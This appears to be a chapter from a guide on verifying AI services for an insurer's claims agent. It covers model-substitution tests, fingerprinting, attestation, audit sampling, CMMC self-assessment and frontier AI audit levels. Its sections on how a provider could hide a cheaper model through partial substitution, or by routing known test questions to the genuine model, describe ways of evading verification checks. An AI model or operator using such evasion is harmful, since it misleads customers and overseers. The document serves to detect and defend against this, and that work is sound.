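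|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September |

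The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

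Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had identified the root causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic attributes all three bugs to its infrastructure. Even if a customer had been able to confirm that the right weights were in use, this probably would not have revealed the bugs, so the service's behaviour is worth checking as well as the model's identity.

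### Asking the model for its name

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Only 8.0% of the 250 answers named the exact model. Another 56.4% were correct but vague, such as those giving just the company or the model family. The remaining 35.6% were wrong, and most of those named a different company.

If a model gives the wrong name for itself, that is weak evidence that the provider has substituted another model. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. The seven wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be, so Li and colleagues concluded that the claims were hallucinations and that nobody had relabelled a rival's model. This comparison makes simple relabelling unlikely, although a developer could still have trained its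 model on a rival's answers.

In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Models probably learn these names from training text, which mentions the best-known companies most often.

A model's answer about its identity also depends on how the question is worded. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash typically said yes when asked whether it was Claude.

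A correct name proves just as little, because the service's operator can supply it in a hidden instruction. Cai and colleagues told three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, which made them much harder to identify by asking. Models also answered fewer than 5% of the researchers' questions about their size or compression correctly.

The model name in an API response is also the provider's own claim rather than a measurement. The insurer can still use it to notice a change that the provider made openly but the insurer had overlooked.

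### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this check as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service, using the same questions and settings. For an open model, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. The insurer has no copy of its closed model, but it can use answers it saved from the service on 3 November. The test can then show that the service has changed since that day, but not which model it was running on either date.

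The test measures the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two reference answers, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple *k* that counts the positions where two answers match. If the two sets come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the discrepancy is close to zero.

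Suppose the insurer asks for a three-word description of the same photograph four times on 3 November and four times today:

| Saved on 3 November | Collected today |
|---|---|
| small dent left | minor dent left |
| small dent front | minor scratch left |
| small scratch left | minor damage front |
| small dent left | minor dent front |

Let *k* be the share of positions where two answers have the same word. It averages 0.667 for pairs of November answers, 0.500 for pairs of today's answers, and 0.3125 for pairs with one answer from each day. The discrepancy is 0.667 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.3125 = 0.542.

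To find out whether 0.542 is unusually large, the insurer divides all eight answers into two groups of four in each of the 35 possible ways. If the service had not changed, the actual division by date would be no more likely than any other to give the largest discrepancy. Here it does give the largest, and the next largest is 0.444. The chance of this happening without a real change is 1 in 35, or 2.9%, which is below the usual limit of 5%, so the test reports a change. With hundreds of answers there are too many divisions to try them all, so a program tries about a thousand random ones.

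The main difference in the example is that the service now writes "minor" where it used to write "small". The insurer might not care about that. The test detects a change in the answers, but somebody still has to judge whether they have become worse.

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, for a total of 250 answers from each of the two sources being compared. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing weights stored in 16 bits from the same weights in 32 bits. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but its power fell to about 75% for swaps between closely related Llama models.

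They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per audit. Its false-alarm limit was 1% per test, so chance alone would explain very few of the 11. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could alter the answers.

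A provider can also fail because it has misconfigured its service, so a flag does not prove dishonesty. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that the researchers shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

### How a substitution can escape the test

A dishonest provider can hide a cheaper model by using it for only some requests. If a share *π* of the answers comes from the substitute, the average answer moves that fraction of the way towards the substitute's. The discrepancy is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *π*² of its full size. For example, if the provider substitutes a fifth of its answers, the discrepancy is 4% of its full size.

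Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. These results are much worse than Gao and colleagues' median power, but that median also covers larger changes, such as 4-bit compression and watermarking.

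Other checks on text alone did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores overlapped too much to be useful for most of the models. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a test set should resemble the customer's ordinary requests.

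### Cheaper tests and audits of resellers

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check which model is answering by using five questions with few possible answers, such as a request to pick a letter, a number or a colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer. The tester asks each question 50 times, uses a chi-squared test to compare the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored reference answers per question, and combines the five results. For each of the four models the researchers examined closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model, and collecting the reference answers cost less than $1.

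The substitutes in these experiments were different models, not compressed copies of the same one, so the test may not detect compressed copies as accurately. The test is also very sensitive to settings. When the researchers gave DeepSeek Flash an extra instruction, such as to answer in the JSON data format, the test wrongly reported a substitution in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes. The insurer would therefore have to keep its settings fixed. If the test reports a substitution, the insurer should first check whether it changed something itself.

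Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, matched 11 of the endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

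To learn how reliable their tools were, Zhang and colleagues also ran them on six endpoints whose real models they knew:

| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, LLMmap should wrongly flag fewer than one endpoint in 24. The real rate may have been higher, because four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose such a model. Some of the other mismatches look more like fraud. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

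The most worrying result for customers was that endpoints could pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official service. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, tests for this kind of failure. Any company can host Kimi K2, and Moonshot's vendor verifier sends the same requests to these hosts and to Moonshot's own service. It compares how often each service calls a tool and whether the calls follow the required format. The comparison reveals little about compression or hidden prompts, but it covers what an agent needs most from its model. A malformed call to the insurer's payment tool could stop a claim even if every model weight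 were correct.

### Evidence that the provider supplies

Some providers return the probability that the model gave to each word it chose. These probabilities are sensitive to much smaller changes in the model than the text is, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But checking them properly requires a reference copy of the model, which rules out closed models, and they also vary a little with hardware. In March 2025, OpenAI's API could return probabilities for the 20 most likely words at each step, while Anthropic's returned none. A provider that wants to avoid such checks can stop returning the probabilities.

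Activation fingerprints use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer after every 32 words or word fragments. Large values are the least affected by rounding, so they stay nearly the same on different hardware. To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Its 128 two-byte coefficients and one more two-byte number make a fingerprint of 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the activations for the same text.

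The verifier then runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and compares the activations, allowing for small differences. Checking the text this way is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the words at once. In tests with three open models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

The method needs open weights and a cooperative provider, so the insurer cannot use it with its closed model. It also doesn't prove that the genuine model wrote the answer. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the genuine model over the text to produce a valid fingerprint. A later method called DiFR addresses this by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. The verifier can then work out which words the genuine model would have chosen and compare them with the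 answer, allowing for small numerical differences.

Attested inference replaces the second run with evidence from hardware. The provider runs the model in a protected virtual machine, which reports digests of the serving program and the weights through remote attestation. To tie answers to that report, the program creates a key inside the protected machine and includes the key's digest in the report. It then uses the key to secure the customer's connection or to sign each answer. A customer who has checked the report knows that an answer protected by this key came from that program and those weights.

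Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 2.9% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. With a single request, it produced 15% less text per second. A busy provider could probably accept the slowdown measured at 64 requests, so unwillingness to offer attestation may be a bigger obstacle than speed.

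The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Somebody also has to publish the expected digests and inspect the serving program, since the digest of an uninspected program proves only that the program hasn't changed. For a closed model, the weights' digest likewise shows that the weights haven't changed, but not how the provider trained them. If Anthropic had used attestation in August 2025 and approved the code that exposed the compiler bug, every check would have passed.

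In a version certificate, the provider states which model `large-latest` referred to between two dates. This needs no special hardware but relies on the provider's honesty. It would still help the insurer in a dispute, because the provider could not later deny what it had certified for November. The certificate would be more useful if it also listed the numerical precision and the release of the serving software, because one that covers only the weights would remain accurate even if the provider installed faulty serving code. Attestation could then confirm those details independently.

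### What a small organisation can do

The insurer can take most of the useful steps without its provider's help. It should first replace `large-latest` with the dated name `large-2026-09-14`, if the provider accepts it, and note when the provider plans to retire that version. That date is the insurer's deadline for testing the next version.

The insurer can then use two fixed test sets to check for other changes. The first is a handful of simple questions like those of Miao and colleagues, which the insurer sends straight to the model without its own system prompt. Their highest cost estimate is $0.048 for 250 requests, so a daily test would cost less than $18 a year. The second is 100 old claims with known correct decisions and no personal details, which the insurer runs through a copy of the whole agent that cannot make payments.

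Using both sets helps locate the cause of a change. If the answers to the simple questions change, the cause is probably on the provider's side, because those questions don't use the insurer's prompt or tools. If only the claims go wrong, the insurer should check its own recent changes first. The provider could still be the cause, since the resellers' Gemini endpoints had the right fingerprint but failed on harder questions.

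A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore it. A stricter alarm threshold, with a rate of 0.1%, would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes.

Suppose the agent normally gets 95 of 100 claims right and the insurer sets the alarm at ten or more errors. If each claim has the same independent chance of an error, an unchanged agent will trigger the alarm in about 3% of runs, and an agent whose accuracy has fallen to 85% will trigger it in about 94%. Run weekly, the test would produce one or two false alarms a year.

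Neither set would reliably catch a rare fault. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 250 requests would have included about two bad answers, too few to notice. Sticky routing could hide the fault entirely, because all the test requests might go to an unaffected server. The insurer can reduce this risk by spreading its tests over the day and opening new connections.

It should also run simple checks on every real answer for problems such as unexpected alphabets, malformed tool calls and unusually large payments. After the bugs, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

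Alarms should go to the head of claims, who is accountable for model changes. A sensible first step is to have a person approve every payment while the platform team repeats the test and asks the provider what has changed. If the head of claims then accepts the new behaviour, the team collects new reference answers. The team should not update these answers automatically, because a model that got slightly worse every week would then pass every test.

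## Independent assessment of an organisation's claims

The insurer can now read its containers' digests every hour and test its model every day, but its customers and its supervisor see only what it chooses to report. The insurer, in turn, sees only what the vendor of its damage-estimate server chooses to report. An outside assessor can help in both cases, provided the assessor does more than repeat an organisation's records.

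### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor that depends on its client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, mostly advice. Enron collapsed the following year, after publishing misleading accounts.

An organisation can influence an assessment by means other than money. If the platform team picks ten tickets for the assessor to examine, it will probably leave out the one from 17 November. An assessor who may read the patching policy but not log in to the cluster can confirm only that the policy exists. An assessor who accepts a screenshot of the insurer's dashboard, instead of reading the digest from the cluster, is relying on the insurer's evidence. An organisation that controls the final report can also withhold it if the findings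 are bad.

The usual arrangements differ on all these points:

| Assessor | Who usually pays | Who chooses the sample | Access | Who sees the findings | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | The auditors | Nearly everything inside, little at suppliers | The board | Own tests and internal records |
| A customer's auditor | The customer | The customer, within the contract | Whatever the contract allows | The customer | The supplier's records |
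| Certification body | The organisation | The assessor, within a scope the organisation proposes | Documents, staff and systems in scope | The organisation, while others see the certificate | The organisation's records, with some tests |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | The regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The regulator, which may publish within the law | Own inspections or the organisation's reports |
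| Specialist AI assessor | Often the AI developer | Both sides, by negotiation | Whatever the developer grants | Both sides, with publication subject to the contract | Own tests of the system |

Internal audit, the third of the three lines, has the best access, but outsiders may hesitate to rely on a company's own employees. Regulators have the strongest powers but often don't use them. In April 2026, for example, FedRAMP had cloud providers report the state of their own Cisco firewalls on a form. Specialist AI assessors gather the most evidence themselves, but developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

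A contract can correct some of these weaknesses. The insurer could pay the assessor but have its board appoint the firm for a single fixed term, so that the firm does not risk losing a renewal by writing a harsh report. The contract could also let the assessor draw its own sample and send serious findings directly to the insurer's supervisor.

### How many records to check

At the earlier company with 1,000 deployments, owners reported that 816 had the patch. An assessor cannot inspect all 816, so they must decide how many to inspect to find out whether some of the reports are false.

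If a share *f* of the reports is false, a report chosen at random is true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such reports are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The assessor wants this probability to be at most 5%, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false report:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, the assessor needs to check 59 randomly chosen reports if 5% are false, and 299 if 1% are false. Dividing 3 by the share of false reports gives almost the same answers, 60 and 300, without a calculator.

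Finding no false reports in a sample doesn't prove that every report is true. If 1% of the reports were false, an assessor who checked 59 would still find no false ones 55% of the time. Finding one false report among 59 is also weak evidence of how many are false overall, because the real share could plausibly be anything from below 0.1% to about 9%.

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the whole list. With 41 false reports among 816, 57 checks are enough, because the assessor never checks the same report twice. The formula is much less accurate for short lists. If one of the insurer's 14 registered agents had a false record, 13 checks would miss it 7% of the time, so the assessor would have to check all 14.

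It also assumes that every check recognises a false report. If checks recognise only 80% of false reports, the assessor has to replace *f* with 0.8 × *f*, and a 5% share then requires 74 checks instead of 59.

The assessor must draw records at random from the whole list. Suppose the company has eight business units and all 41 false reports come from one of them. An assessor that visits only three randomly chosen units to save on travel has at most a 37.5% chance of finding a false report, however many records it checks there.

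The most important assumption is that the list is complete. This company's inventory omits 150 deployments, and the assessor could check all 816 reports without finding any of them. Financial auditors handle the same problem by picking entries from the books and looking for the goods in the warehouse, then picking goods in the warehouse and looking for them in the books. Here, the assessor would also pick running deployments from cloud bills or network traffic and look for them in the inventory. Since 15% of deployments are missing from the inventory, a random sample of 19 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing deployment.

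### Self-assessment in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has tried self-assessment on a very large scale. Contractors that handle its sensitive but unclassified information must meet the 110 security requirements of the NIST standard SP 800-171, and for years they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2020 the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to add outside checks.

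The first phase of CMMC, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. The second would have required roughly 80,000 companies to use an accredited outside assessor, according to Poireault (2026) in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*. It was due to start on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. Officials had to remove the requirement from contracts and calls for bids, according to *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Cohen Seglias. Contractors must still meet the standard, which the Pentagon enforces through self-assessments and selected government inspections.

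The Department of War gave cost as its main reason for changing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argues that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 per company, or $2.4 billion to $4 billion for 80,000 companies. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also acknowledged that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

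There were far too few CMMC assessors. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits them, counted just over 110 assessment firms in August and about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025. At that average pace, certifying the remaining 78,000 would take about 60 years. However, the pace was rising, and the Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had called for thousands of assessors.

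Supporters of certification reply that self-assessment has already failed. The Cyber AB says the department has empirical evidence of this. However, the Cyber AB gives no error rate, and its own role depends on certification continuing. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also argues against loosening the standard.

The Cyber AB's most persuasive evidence is its admission that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the later outside assessments. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, the department had asked whether self-assessments made companies more secure or served only compliance. In its answer, the Cyber AB explained that security staff who report a gap to their managers may appear to be reporting their own poor performance. The insurer's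 engineers have the same conflict of interest when they reopen a patch ticket.

Other evidence supports this. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two industry surveys that found this pattern. None of this evidence shows what share of self-assessments is wrong, because inspectors do not usually choose companies at random and confidence does not measure accuracy.

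The department could estimate the share of false self-assessments to within about five percentage points by inspecting 400 contractors at random. At $50,000 each, the inspections would cost $20 million, less than 1% of the cost of assessing all 80,000. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to delay universal certification, but it doesn't rule out a random sample.

By September, more than 1,100 organisations had answered the department's request for comments, and over half of them supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of them would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence about security. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform.

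### The White House attestation form

Civilian agencies had a lighter system. In 2022 the White House budget office told them to use software only from producers that attested to following NIST's practices for secure development. CISA later published a common form for this, which a company officer signed. The form didn't need an outside check, though a producer could choose to have an outside assessment instead.

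An executive order of January 2025 would have required producers to send supporting evidence for CISA to validate. A second order removed that plan in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the common requirement. The office argued that the process was burdensome and unproven, and that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs according to its own risks, and may still use the form or ask for an SBOM.

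The case for the common form was that a supplier could answer once for the whole government and a named officer had to vouch for the answer. Without it, a supplier may get different questions from every agency, and a small agency may not know what to ask. But the government does not appear to have published any comparison between the signed forms and what suppliers did, so neither side can show how accurate the forms were. The forms also covered how a company developed its software, so even with an accurate form, an agency could not have known from it which version it was running.

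Under the two policies as they now stand, defence contractors still have to make a statement about their security, but fewer will face an outside check. Software producers selling to civilian agencies may not have to make a statement at all.

### When a security statement is untrue

A signed statement can have legal consequences even if nobody checks it at the time. Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An insider who reports the fraud by filing a suit can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

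The contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025) requires an "affirming official" to affirm continuous compliance. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a centre that helps North Carolina companies win military contracts, concludes that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments.

These settlements with the US Justice Department concerned untrue statements about security:

| Organisation | Settlement | Main allegation |
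|---|---|---|
| Penn State University | $1.25 million, October 2024 | It failed to meet security requirements in 15 contracts and gave misleading dates for correcting this |
| MORSECORP, a defence contractor | $4.6 million, March 2025 | It left a high self-assessed score in place after learning that the score was wrong |
| Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines | $9.8 million, July 2025 | It sold machines with software vulnerabilities to federal agencies while claiming they met security standards |
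| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | It reported a score for an invented environment instead of the systems it used for defence work |

MORSECORP had given itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the government's record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The government, its customer, didn't learn of the lower score for almost a year because the consultant reported it only to the company.

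Insiders started all four cases. They had access that an outside assessor rarely gets, and they did not need the organisation's permission to report what they knew. But the process is slow. MORSECORP, for example, settled more than four years after submitting its score. We also can't calculate how many statements are false from settlements, because they include only cases that somebody reported and the government could pursue.

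The Act protects only government money. If the damage-estimate vendor lied to the insurer, the insurer would have to rely on its contract or on general laws against misrepresentation. The insurer would then need the vendor's exact statement, its date and the name of the person who made it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports cover

Private customers usually ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. For ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body examines how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and process for correcting problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. An auditor may pick the insurer's claims agent as an example and ask for its risk assessment, but doesn't have to establish which harness release is paying claims that day.

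A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

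The provider describes its own system and writes its own controls. If the damage-estimate vendor's control reads "engineers install critical patches within 30 days", the auditor may select 25 patches and compare the dates on their tickets. This is useful evidence of an orderly process, but if the auditor accepts closed tickets as proof that the patches were installed, it will repeat any mistake like the one the insurer made on 17 November.

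Before relying on such a report, the insurer should read several parts of it:

- the system description, to see whether it includes the damage-estimate service
- the list of excluded suppliers, which may include the company that hosts the model
- the exceptions, where the auditor describes controls that failed
- the dates, because a report for a period ending on 30 September does not cover November.

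Vendors often fill that last gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the report, which is another self-attestation.

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents. When they excluded monitoring, they found almost no correlation between vendors' compliance certifications and the agents' own defences. A vendor can run its company carefully and still sell an agent without a sandbox. This suggests that the insurer should ask about the agent separately. The result depends on their scoring method and on what vendors publish, so it doesn't prove that certification has no effect.

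### What developers of AI agents disclose

In the same work, Neelou and colleagues gave agents credit for defences such as isolation and input filters, and found in June 2026 that public evidence supported only 17% of those credits. The evidence could be published research, code that anyone can inspect or documented compliance. The share of defences that outsiders have verified could be higher or lower than 17%, because public code counts as evidence even if nobody independent has tested it, and a thorough private assessment might not count at all.

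Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) calls the assessment independent, as do Neelou and two colleagues. All three list an affiliation with Adversa AI, a security company that tests AI systems and hosts the report on its website. Contributors also came from other organisations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST. Adversa AI could benefit if buyers conclude that agents need more testing, but readers can check individual scores against the published scoring rules and agent profiles.

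Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in an academic survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share of missing entries was highest for business agents (66%) and lowest for chat agents (44%).

Developers had documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The researchers found no published results from developers' own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had a system card (a document describing a system's risks and tests) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. Testing the model can't replace testing the agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the harness.

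Compliance standards were more common, and only five agents had none. HubSpot Breeze, a business agent, had certifications and had undergone a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. But HubSpot didn't publish the test's method or results.

Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. If an entry is missing, the company may therefore have run tests but kept the results private. The index also describes the agents as of the end of 2025, and developers may have published more since. The insurer can ask a vendor for the missing information and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

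### Levels of assurance for frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable models, and to have access to confidential information. They recommend auditing the whole company, because a test of one model says nothing about models that the company uses only internally. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of a report know how much it can establish:

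| Level | Duration | Typical access | Chance of detecting deliberate deception | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents | Very low | Available |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Parts of the system's internals, logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Low for sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
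| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, any process, continuous monitoring | High for most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Training data, weights, hardware and unannounced inspections | High enough to rule out significant deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the last three levels assumed further investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

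Even when everyone is honest, auditors at AAL-1 can miss differences between a company's documents and its practice, because they largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. People who move between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before working on related matters. A public-interest body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies.

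Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and those organisations could gain work from the proposal. As of January 2026, only AAL-1 of the proposal's levels had been tried, in early pilots, and the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

The insurer is far too small to need such an audit itself, but it could ask its model provider for one. It should then check the model version and dates in the report against `large-2026-09-14`, the model that judges its claims, because an audit of an earlier model may not apply.

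### A yearly audit or a continuous feed

An audit describes a system that may soon change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under a strict version of this rule, an audit of the insurer's claims agent would stop being valid at the next harness upgrade. The assessor should therefore examine how the insurer approves and checks changes, as well as the versions in use at the time of the audit.

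A yearly check finds drift an average of six months after it begins, compared with half an hour for the insurer's hourly script. At PreVeil's prices for a CMMC assessment, repeating a full audit every month would cost a company $360,000 to $600,000 a year. An automated check costs almost nothing to run once the script is written, though somebody has to maintain it and investigate its alarms.

Interest in continuous evidence is growing in defence too. SC Media reports that Davies wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single moment. Leslie Beavers, a former deputy to the Pentagon's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that accountability should be more continuous and measure outcomes instead of compliance steps.

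However, the audited organisation still produces the evidence. If the insurer's platform team writes the script, runs it and sends the results to an assessor, the assessor receives hourly self-reports instead of yearly ones. The team could edit the results to hide an old release, or it could forget a cluster and send accurate readings from all the others.

The insurer can weaken this objection in several ways. It can give the assessor a read-only account to query Kubernetes directly. It can store the readings in an append-only log, so that nobody can change old readings unnoticed. Where the stakes justify the effort, the assessor can send its own random challenge for remote attestation, so that the insurer's staff would have to break the hardware's security to fake an answer.

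The assessor can also test the feed with deliberate errors, by starting harmless containers with unapproved digests at times the platform team doesn't know and counting how many the feed reports. If the feed reports all of 59 independent attempts, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of errors of that kind. The test containers should not hold payment keys, so that a missed one cannot harm a customer.

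These measures cannot detect a system that the insurer never connected to the feed. Georgia Tech's settlement concerned a score that did not describe the systems in use, and a feed can have the same fault if it covers only a well-kept test cluster. Somebody therefore has to visit periodically to look for agents missing from the inventory.

Confidentiality is harder to manage with a feed than with a yearly report. A live list of versions shows an attacker which containers remain unpatched, and it could leak from any customer who has a copy. The insurer could give the details only to the assessor and let customers see whether the latest check passed, when it ran and what it covered. This makes the assessor a valuable target, so it should receive digests and dates but no credentials that can change anything.

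A feed also doesn't remove the risk that an assessor becomes too close to its client. An assessor that helps design the monitoring and then judges it is examining its own work. The insurer could have one firm build the feed and another test it, and replace the testing firm after a fixed term. This costs more, and a replacement may be hard to find in a field with few qualified firms.

Even an accurate and complete feed may report a problem too late. Neelou and colleagues estimate that 38% of the agents they scored can complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. The insurer's claims agent can pay out many times between two hourly readings, so the €500 limit and the short-lived payment key are still necessary.

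A sensible arrangement for the claims agent would be hourly readings that the assessor can query directly, an extra review after a serious incident or a change of model, and one unannounced visit a year. During the visit, the assessor would also check who can edit the approved list and ask the accountable owners to show how they would stop the agent.
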